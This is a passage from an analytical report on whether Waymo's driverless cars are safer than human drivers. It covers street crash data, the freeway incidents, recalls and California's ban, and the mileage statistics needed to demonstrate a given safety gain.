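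Driverless cars have their weakest record in front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of all police-reported freeway crashes. On streets, these collisions account for 48% of the injury crashes Waymo's cars had, compared with 17% of those human drivers would have had. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Waymo's own airbags went off 95% less often than those of human-driven cars, while the reduction for airbags in any vehicle was 82%. This difference fits with Waymo's cars being hit from behind, because the car that is hit often doesn't fire its airbags while the car that hits it does.

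Among crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions where human drivers would have had 13, and 19 secondary crashes where they would have had 30. Neither difference is statistically significant, so neither can be counted as an improvement. Head-on collisions are among the most lethal crashes on freeways.

### A count by the insurance industry's researchers

The figures so far come from Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash happened, which left 736 crashes.

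The researchers then read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they always answered yes if an airbag had gone off, because that implies a hard impact and an expensive repair. They answered no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes were judged reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 its former rival Cruise, 10 Amazon's Zoox and 10 other companies.

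Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 89 crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 driverless crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate for people driving in the same areas in the same years. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own estimate of 82%. Waymo adjusts the human crash count for unreported crashes, while IIHS adjusts the driverless count.

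Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers should have about the same rate of each. On that assumption, the Waymo car was the one in front in about 87% of its rear-end crashes.

The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo's figure of 90% is not directly comparable with the 35%, because it covers only crashes with injuries and a later, much longer period. Where the cars drove probably matters too. IIHS used regional mileage, and Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for where Waymo's cars drove raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in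 San Francisco by 38%. That adjustment would increase the city's reduction from 35% to about 53%.

People also fail to report many crashes that meet the legal threshold, so the IIHS method probably makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it is. The study isn't fully independent of the industry, because the mileage comes from Waymo and Teoh co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. It still matters, because researchers outside the company read the reports themselves and reached a similar answer. They call reading every narrative "unsustainable" as fleets grow, and IIHS wants better national data instead.

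### Insurance claims

Liability claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because people file them against the driver they hold responsible. Waymo summarizes two studies of such claims that it worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the second, which covered 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with drivers of newer cars, it had 86% fewer property damage claims.

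The reduction in injury claims in the larger study is bigger than the reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's crash data. This difference would be expected if other drivers cause most of the crashes Waymo still has. Better driving by the robotaxi can do least to prevent crashes that other drivers cause, and a fleet on a freeway would still share the road with the same drivers.

### The dispute over the street record

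In January 2026 the writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The Argument then published a rebuttal, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose author discloses being married to a Google employee.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "robotaxis". Zipper wrote about the industry as a whole, and there he has a point, because nobody can calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox without knowing their mileage. The reply is that a city decides whether to let in Waymo in particular, and Waymo has published a long record.

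Zipper quoted Henry Liu, an expert who said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lack the raw data. Waymo does offer its crash list, mileage and comparisons for download. Timothy Lee, whose publication checks Waymo's crash reports and has occasionally found errors in them, told The Argument that nothing obvious was missing, but agreed that the analysis would be more credible if it came from someone else. The IIHS study, published half a year later, partly answers that objection.

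Another expert in Zipper's article noted that robotaxis are sometimes empty, so their crashes involve fewer people who could be injured. This must lower the injury rate a little, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

The sharpest argument was about deaths. Zipper cited the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 80 million, but according to The Argument, he misread it as one per 123 million. He then compared it with the miles Waymo's cars had driven per fatal crash they were involved in, which is a different unit. By September 2025 they had been in two such crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million. Waymo looks about twice as deadly as human drivers when compared with the 123 million figure, but slightly safer when compared with the matching human rate, which The Argument puts at one fatal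 crash involvement per 56 million miles.

Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. In one of the two crashes, which involved seven vehicles, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, which involved three, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the rider. Waymo's share was therefore 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Depending on how deaths are counted, the same two crashes can make Waymo look twice as dangerous as human drivers or more than three times as safe. Neither crash is good evidence of how Waymo drives, and Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a comparison of deaths.

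Waymo's other evidence on deaths comes from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own system on crashes chosen from one suburb.

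Zipper also worried that robotaxis would increase total driving. Waymo replies that driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates the growth required. If robotaxis have an injury crash rate 82% below that of human drivers, they would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Zipper's doubts about Waymo's safety on streets already had weak support in January, and they have less now that the record has more than doubled. The same doubts would have been justified about freeways.

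### Freeway service and its first pause

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on November 12, 2025. It offered them around the clock, but at first only to some of the riders who had signed up to try new features. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article on the launch, the app chose a freeway only if it made the trip substantially faster. Freeway routes could cut travel time in the Bay Area by as much as half. Waymo later extended the service to Miami and Austin.

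Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had better information about closures. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes these events.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed construction lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo said its software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a rider's post that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops." Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

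On June 8, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns its cars and can change their software remotely, so a recall rarely requires taking them to a garage. The update improved how the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

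Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, according to the filing, but Bay Area riders waited until about the end of July. A separate recall in May dealt with flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on higher-speed roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

### The November ban

The June update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The Route 101 incident on November 5 fell within the first period.

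A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Patrol cars were slowing traffic across all lanes, a maneuver called a traffic break, when the Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's ban took effect on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that a spokesperson for the Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. He noted that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and fixes. The order applies to both of Waymo's permits, one for driverless testing and one for public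 service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The order became public on November 17, along with Waymo's nationwide pause. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but there were eleven in under six weeks, after a software update meant to prevent them, which fits the department's description better.

Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police directing traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the intersection recall followed a collision in which something blocked a Waymo car's view of the officer whose directions it was following. Waymo had finished the intersection update on November 6, but as of November 30 it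 had no fix for the closed lanes. Rivers reports that the remedy for now was to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo can return to California's freeways once it shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no date. Waymo still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

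### Why there is no freeway crash rate yet

Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a comparison, partly because its freeway service has been limited. Freeway rides began with a small group of riders, covered five areas and stopped twice in a year. Test miles with a specialist in the car won't add to the record, because they aren't rider-only miles.

Waymo doesn't make clear whether its 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. It describes them as all miles driven without a human driver in the cities it serves, but compares them with human crash rates on surface streets. If some of the miles were on freeways, the human baseline would be too high for those miles, and the reported reduction in crashes would be slightly too large. For example, if 30 million of the miles were on freeways and people crashed half as often there, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about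 81%.

Driverless freight trucks could in principle provide freeway evidence sooner, since long-distance freight travels mostly on freeways. California opened its roads to them only recently, under rules approved on April 28, 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Even a long, clean record for trucks would be weak evidence about robotaxis, because a loaded truck needs much more room to stop and does more damage when it hits something. The freeway baselines of Scanlon and colleagues also exclude heavy trucks, so judging driverless trucks would require a baseline for human truck drivers and published mileage from the trucks' operators.

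### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. The incidents lower its crash rate very slightly, because the miles a car drives through a construction zone count toward its total mileage.

Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. If one in ten led to a collision, eleven in a row without one would still happen about 31% of the time. The chance of hitting someone also depends on where the workers happen to be standing, which has nothing to do with how the car drives. A regulator who waited for the crash rate to rise would act only after a road worker had been hurt.

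Nobody knows how often people drive into closed lanes. Waymo logs what its cars do, but police record crashes, so a driver who passes through some cones without crashing leaves no record. The Argument says that other odd mistakes, such as driving into floodwater, should likewise be judged by how often they happen compared with the dangerous things people do. There is no human figure for closed freeway lanes, so the incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding them. But unlike human drivers, the cars share their software. Seven of them made the same mistake on one day in May, and with a fleet ten times as large, many more could have driven into the same lanes.

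The comparison also leaves out crashes between other vehicles. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, which matches how police records count vehicles. If a Waymo car brakes hard on a freeway and two cars behind it collide without touching it, that crash isn't counted. The method is fair, since it would also exclude the crash if a human had been driving. But if driverless cars brake or stop in traffic more often than people do, the resulting harm to others would not appear in Waymo's rate. This matters more on freeways, where drivers are much less likely to expect a stopped car.

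On streets, too, crash rates leave out violations that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

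## Why ten times safer is harder to reach on freeways

Most of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoid on streets are kinds that seldom happen on freeways, so any improvement there has to come mainly from avoiding other crashes. The most common of these are rear-end collisions, where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest.

### What the freeway crash mix implies

Applying Waymo's street reduction for each type of crash to human drivers' freeway crashes gives a rough forecast. The shares below are midpoints of the ranges that Scanlon and colleagues found for police-reported crashes in five urban areas. The reductions are Waymo's figures for injury crashes on streets.

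| Type of crash | Out of 100 human freeway crashes | Waymo's reduction on streets | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 49 | 48% | 25.5 |
| Lateral | 28 | 82% | 5.0 |
| Single vehicle | 9 | 97% | 0.3 |
| Secondary | 13 | 59% | 5.3 |
| Total | 99 | | 36.1 |

About 36 of the 100 crashes would remain, making the car 2.8 times as safe as human drivers. (The crash missing from the table belongs to the rarer types and hardly affects the result.) A car ten times as safe would have only 10 crashes, but this one would have more than 25 front-to-rear collisions alone. Even if it avoided all of those, it would still have 10.6 crashes of the other three types.

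The mix varies by city, but any combination of these four types within the ranges gives a reduction of roughly 61% to 67%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The calculation applies reductions in injury crashes to a mix of police-reported crashes, most of which injure nobody. Scanlon and colleagues chart the mix for injury crashes on freeways, but they give percentages only for police-reported and fatal crashes. Waymo's street record allows a partial check using injury crashes alone. In these four types of crash, human drivers would have had 364 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 125, which is 66% fewer. The freeway forecast drops to 59% if it uses Waymo's results for crashes that deploy an airbag, because those results are worse for front-to-rear and secondary collisions.

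The forecast also assumes that Waymo's cars would do as well on freeways as on streets, but they could do better or worse. Freeways have no traffic lights, so the cars would spend less time standing still in front of other drivers. But Lee reports that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit except in rare situations, and points out that this could make them much slower than surrounding traffic. Drivers who come up behind a slower car have to brake or change lanes, and some will do it badly.

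### Crashes that other drivers cause

A driver veered toward one of Aurora's self-driving freight trucks at more than 65 miles per hour and hit the left side of its trailer. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* says that the person on board then took control and pulled over safely. By this account the other driver caused the crash, but it would still be included in the truck's crash rate.

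Crashes of this kind limit how safe any car can be while it shares the road with people. If every collision between two cars is entirely one driver's fault, half of the cars in such collisions have a blameless driver. In the freeway mix, 9 out of 100 crashes involve a single vehicle. If all the others are two-car collisions, the car's own driver was blameless in about 45 of the 100.

A machine that never made a mistake, but was no better than the average person at avoiding crashes caused by other people, would still have those 45 crashes, making it 2.2 times as safe as human drivers. To be ten times as safe, it would also have to avoid 78% of them.

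The same limit applies on streets, but there a careful car can escape more of other people's mistakes. When someone runs a red light or turns left across its path, an attentive driver can usually see the danger, and braking often helps. A car about to be hit from behind can do much less, because braking makes the collision worse and, on a busy freeway, the lanes on either side may be full.

Waymo's record on streets fits this explanation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. If both figures held on freeways, front-to-rear collisions would fall by about 65% instead of 48%, and total crashes would fall by about 72%. Of the original 100 crashes, 17 front-to-rear collisions would remain.

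Good driving can prevent some of these crashes. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes a large truck that began to merge too early into the lane of one of Aurora's trucks. Aurora's truck moved over within its lane to make room, and the two didn't touch. A driverless car can also keep a longer gap to the car ahead, so it can slow down gently and give the driver behind more time to react. But nobody has published figures on how many freeway crashes such habits prevent.

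The limit will loosen as the rest of the traffic changes. If other driverless cars were also faultless, a car with only average ability to escape other people's mistakes would become ten times as safe as today's drivers once about 78% of traffic was driverless. Better equipment in human-driven cars would help only a little. Waymo says that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the collisions in which a car hits the one ahead. If every human-driven car had it, Waymo's cars would have fewer crashes, but so would everyone else, so the forecast 64% reduction would rise only to about 69%.

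### Speed, braking and sensor range

A car's braking distance, like its kinetic energy, grows with the square of its speed. A car with speed *v* that brakes at a steady rate *a* travels *v*² ÷ 2*a* before it stops. The table assumes a braking rate of 7 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and a half-second delay before the brakes take effect.

| Speed (miles per hour) | Energy compared with 25 mph | Braking distance | Total, including the delay |
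|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 9 m | 15 m |
| 45 | 3.2 | 29 m | 39 m |
| 65 | 6.8 | 60 m | 75 m |

At 65 miles per hour, the car needs five times as much room to stop as at 25. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 meters per second squared, it would need about 120 meters to stop from 65.

The car therefore has to recognize a hazard from much farther away, which is harder because the sensors capture less detail. At five times the distance, an object looks a fifth as wide and a fifth as tall, so it covers a twenty-fifth of the area in a camera image. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also gets far fewer reflections from it. A piece of tire on the road is easy to make out at 15 meters, but at 75 meters the software may have only a few data points to distinguish the tire from a plastic bag.

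If the software ignores the object, the car may hit something solid at full speed, but if it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the driver behind may run into the car. On a slow street the software can often wait for a better view before it decides.

Detecting a hazard late is also more dangerous at high speed. If the system detects a person in the lane 40 meters ahead, a car going 25 miles per hour stops with about 25 meters to spare, but a car going 65 hits the person at about 49 miles per hour.

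Waymo worked on this problem with trucks before it offered freeway rides in cars. In *How trucks help advance our self driving technology* (2020), Waymo says that trucks are useful for learning about highways because they spend nearly all their time on them. It also says that its sensors can detect objects at great distances, which lets the system respond earlier and move more smoothly.

### Why stopping is not always safe

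When a driverless car on a slow street can't work out what is going on, it can usually stop and ask a remote worker for help. The drivers behind it have time to stop or go around. On a freeway, a car that stops in a lane becomes a hazard.

A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 meters to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 104 meters from 65. Suppose this person is following a truck on a freeway at 65 miles per hour, and the truck changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 60 meters ahead. If the driver can't swerve, the two cars collide at about 55 miles per hour. Passengers in the stopped car could die, even though stopping would have been safe on a side street.

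Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, so this danger would show up in its crash rate. But it would be better to avoid stopping in the lane at all. That requires enough working sensors, computing power and brakes to reach a wide shoulder or an exit after something has failed.

Shoulders aren't always safe either. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) describes a crash on Interstate 5 in California involving a car that had broken down and was parked on a narrow shoulder near an on-ramp. A passing car killed someone who was standing in the lane to deal with it. In another crash, a car hit a stopped motorcycle and its standing rider, and then a truck couldn't avoid the rider lying in the lane. A robotaxi that breaks down could put its passengers in the same danger, especially if they get out.

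Continuing to drive can be just as bad, as when Waymo's cars entered closed construction lanes. In a construction zone, the right response may be to slow down, merge or stop, depending on where the workers are and how fast the traffic behind is moving.

### Rare hazards

Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" at scale without a human backup, as CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025) reports. Jain, an expert who spoke to LAist, took a more relaxed view. He said that freeways have fewer variables and that hands-free freeway driving largely exists, since ordinary cars can already keep their lane and adjust their speed to the car in front.

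Both are probably right, because they describe different parts of driving. Lane keeping and cruise control handle the ordinary miles, while the driver handles hazards such as a mattress in the road, a police officer waving traffic aside or a car coming the wrong way. A driverless system has to handle these too, and a large fleet will encounter a once-in-a-million-miles hazard every week.

If a self-driving car and a wrong-way driver are both going 65 miles per hour, they approach each other at about 58 meters per second, so a self-driving car that detects the other at 300 meters has about five seconds to avoid a crash. Braking isn't enough, because the other driver may keep coming. The car has to move out of the lane, possibly into one that is already occupied. Aurora simulated this situation for a self-driving truck with a car in the next lane. The truck's long-range lidar detected the wrong-way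 driver early enough for the truck to merge and avoid the crash.

These hazards matter more for a tenfold target than their frequency suggests. Pedestrian crashes, though rare, make up 9–21% of fatal freeway crashes. A driverless car that avoided every other fatal crash but was no better than human drivers at avoiding pedestrians would at best barely reach a tenfold reduction, and in most cities it would probably miss. Collisions with oncoming vehicles make up 5–11% of fatal freeway crashes, so doing no better than human drivers at avoiding them could also use up most or all of the 10% that the target allows.

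Developers can't rely on ordinary driving to prepare for such events. Before the public launch, Waymo's cars drove millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, according to *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). *Waymo is hitting the highway* reports that the company also tested on closed courses and in simulation. Engineers can repeat a hazard on a test track as often as they like, but only if they have anticipated it.

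### Where the gain could be larger

Driverless cars could still improve more on fatal freeway crashes than on minor ones. Many people die because a driver was drunk, asleep, speeding or looking at a phone, and the software does none of these things. This difference should matter most in single-vehicle crashes, which make up a much larger share of fatal freeway crashes than of police-reported ones. On streets, Waymo has almost eliminated single-vehicle crashes, with none that deployed an airbag, while human drivers would have had 54.

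Front-to-rear collisions, the weak point in the forecast, also matter less for fatal crashes, because they make up only 9–23% of those on freeways. Applying Waymo's reductions on streets to the midpoint of each crash type's estimated share gives a reduction of about 71% in fatal freeway crashes. This estimate assumes no improvement in head-on collisions and treats the roughly one fifth of fatal crashes outside the published categories as secondary crashes.

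That is better than 64%, but still only 3.4 times as safe as human drivers. The result depends heavily on the reduction in pedestrian crashes. Waymo's 93% reduction comes from streets, where its cars need much less room to stop. If the reduction on freeways were only 50%, the overall reduction in fatal crashes would fall back to 64%.

The real result could also be better than 71%, because the calculation uses reductions in injury crashes of every severity. On streets, Waymo's overall reduction is 82% for all injury crashes and 95% for serious ones. If the reduction grew as much with severity on freeways, a tenfold improvement in fatal crashes would be possible. But the 95% is based on only three crashes and includes the intersection crashes that Waymo's cars are very good at avoiding.

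Replacing a driver who might be drunk with software also leaves the risk from other drunk drivers, who may be all around a robotaxi on a freeway late on a Saturday night. The benefit is therefore clearest when a car would have crashed on its own, and smaller when another driver creates the danger.

### Simulations of fatal crashes

Engineers can test some of this without waiting for real deaths by running their software in reconstructions of human drivers' crashes. The most detailed published study of this kind is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021). It began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why.

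After exclusions, 72 crashes remained. The researchers replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, 91 drivers in all. Of these, 52 had made the first unexpected move and 39 had to respond to someone else's. The researchers ran each simulation five times, kept the worst result, and assumed that the other driver would never brake or swerve.

The software started none of the crashes. Of the 39 in which it had to respond, it avoided 32, made 4 less severe and left 3 unchanged. In 20 of the 32, ordinary defensive driving was enough, with no hard braking or swerving. In all 4 of the milder crashes, someone turned left in front of the car at the last moment, and the car's speed at impact was 19–66% lower than the human driver's.

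In all 3 unchanged crashes, another driver hit the car from behind. One car was waiting at a red light, one had just started to move on a green light, and one was traveling at a constant speed. These were the only crashes in the study where the car was hit from behind, and the software avoided none of them. Three cases are very few, but they are the study's closest match to the most common type of freeway crash.

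The study included only roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less, so it has no freeway crashes. The software avoided all 10 crashes in which it had to respond to a pedestrian, but a car needs nearly twice as much room to stop from 65 miles per hour as from 45. It also avoided both cars that came at it from the oncoming lane, once by braking and once by moving to the right within its lane, but it would have had less time to do either at freeway speeds. The researchers simulated the limits of the car's sensors, but they reconstructed each crash only one way and left hardware and software failures to Waymo's other safety checks.

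Aurora's simulations are closer to freeway conditions, although they concern trucks. Beuse, writing for Aurora, describes fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the company's route between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation it prevented all of them. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reports that the company looked at 32 crashes and considered 29 relevant.

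In 2024 Aurora did the same with 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County and found that its system would not have caused any of them. These are company announcements, with much less detail than Waymo's paper. Aurora also changed some of the scenarios it describes. For example, it added a difficult merge to the one with the person beside the broken-down car.

Aurora's results are good evidence that an automated truck can avoid the mistakes that lead human drivers into fatal freeway crashes. But a tenfold improvement also depends on avoiding crashes that other drivers start. Aurora simulated some of those but doesn't report how often its system avoided them.

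## How many miles it takes to know

Simulations can suggest how a driverless car would handle a crash, but measuring how often it crashes takes real driving, and serious crashes are rare. The average licensed American drives about 14,000 miles a year. According to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), a typical driver would have a police-reported crash about once in 38 years and a fatal one about once in 6,877 years. A fleet of average drivers would therefore travel about 180 times as many miles per fatal crash as per police-reported crash.

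### The zero-event rule

The simplest case is a fleet that has had no deaths. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when n is 3/r. So a fleet that drives 3/r miles without a death either has a rate below r or has had luck that would occur at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below r.

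In 2023 the human death rate per 100 million miles was 0.59 on freeways and 1.60 on streets. To show that it was below those rates, a fleet would need about 510 million death-free miles on freeways and 190 million on streets. The freeway rate fell to 0.56 in 2024, which raises the freeway distance to about 535 million. To show that it was ten times as safe as people in 2023, a fleet would need 5.1 billion death-free miles on freeways and 1.9 billion on streets. (Strictly, the rule fits fatal crashes better than deaths, because one crash can kill several people.)

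A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers would rarely pass under this rule. Over 510 million freeway miles, it would have three deaths on average and only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and even one with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four.

ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, uses this rule to set how far developers must drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if a hazardous event occurs during the test, the developer may have to modify the system and start again, depending on how severe the event could have been. The developer can't keep driving until the numbers improve, because each extra chance to pass makes an unsafe system more likely to pass.

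### Kalra and Paddock's estimates

Goodall applied this reasoning to heavy trucks in 2014. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), a later copy of his article, estimates that an automated truck would have to drive 241 million miles without a death to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver.

The best-known calculation came two years after Goodall's, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. Kalra and Paddock worked out the distances for deaths, injuries and crashes, using the 2013 human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

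| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, by having no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

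The last row also assumes 80% power, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test four times out of five. A fleet that was only 5% safer would need to drive 215 billion miles to show the difference in its death rate.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any they knew of. Those cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone.

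Their conclusion has held up for deaths but not for injuries. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that rate they cover the imaginary fleet's yearly distance in less than six weeks. They passed the table's 161 million miles for injuries long ago, but the 11 billion miles for deaths would take about 55 years at the same pace.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the distances are also too short, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. That rate is an estimate, and it keeps changing. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Comparing two uncertain rates takes more miles than comparing one uncertain rate with a fixed number.

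### Koopman's 20 years

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo, then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, would need about 20 years without a death to show that its cars were as safe as the average driver. If people have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, the zero-event rule requires 300 million miles without one. Waymo would have needed 23 years to drive that far at five miles a ride, or 13 million miles a year, and 16.5 years at seven miles a ride.

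Waymo grew much faster than that. It had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 4 million each week, so it probably passed 300 million in August. At its current pace it would cover the whole distance in about a year and a half. Koopman's estimate of 20 years assumed no growth and is now badly out of date, but his estimate of the distance still holds.

Waymo has not met the condition of zero deaths, however. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes by September 2025. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. All three crashes count regardless of fault, as they would in the human rate.

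If those were the only fatal crashes in about 290 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 1.0 per 100 million miles, compared with about 1.8 for human drivers by The Argument's estimate. With only three crashes, though, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 2.7. Koopman has since estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles, according to Zipper's *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). Waymo would reach that distance in about eight years at its current pace, or in about three if its mileage doubled every year.

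But most of those miles are on streets. If a tenth of Waymo's driving were on freeways, it would drive about 20 million freeway miles a year and need about 25 years to reach 510 million. So an estimate of 20 years or more may still be about right for freeways.

### Fleets that do have crashes

Most fleets will have some crashes, and researchers then need a different calculation. Scanlon and colleagues used power analysis, a standard way to plan how much data a study needs. The following formula closely reproduces their results:

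miles = (z₁√λ_human + z₂√λ_ADS)² ÷ (λ_human − λ_ADS)²

Here λ_human is the human crash rate and λ_ADS is the assumed crash rate of the driverless fleet. With z₁ = 1.96, the chance of finding a difference when none exists is at most 5%. With z₂ = 0.84, the chance of finding a real difference is 80%.

The human rate of fatal crashes on Phoenix's freeways is about 5 vehicles per billion miles, so a fleet with 75% fewer would have a rate of 1.25. The top of the formula is (1.96 × 2.236 + 0.84 × 1.118)², or 28.3, and the bottom is 3.75², or 14.1. The fleet would therefore need to drive 2.0 billion miles. Scanlon and colleagues get 1.9 billion, which matches the result for a human rate of 5.4, which rounds to 5.

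One study of five areas found that a fleet with 75% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles to show that it was safer, and one with 25% fewer would need 8.4 to 21.4 billion. For police-reported crashes, the same reductions would take only 1.8 to 6.5 million miles and 21 to 75 million miles, respectively. Within each range, the distances are shorter for areas where people crash more.

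The formula is easier to understand with distance expressed as the number of crashes human drivers would have had over it, which depends only on how much safer the fleet is. The table lists this number and the equivalent miles on Phoenix's freeways, using human rates of 0.7 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles and 5.4 in fatal crashes per billion miles.

| True reduction | Crashes people would have had | Miles, injury crashes | Miles, fatal crashes |
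|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 116 | 165 million | 21 billion |
| 50% | 26 | 37 million | 4.8 billion |
| 75% | 10 | 14 million | 1.9 billion |
| 90% | 6 | 9 million | 1.1 billion |

The last row shows how many miles a fleet that is ten times as safe as human drivers would need to drive to show that it is safer than they are. Showing that it is ten times as safe would take several billion miles.

The table also shows why the evidence on streets is already strong. The IIHS study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers there had about four such crashes per million miles, so roughly 3 million miles would have been enough to detect a reduction that large.

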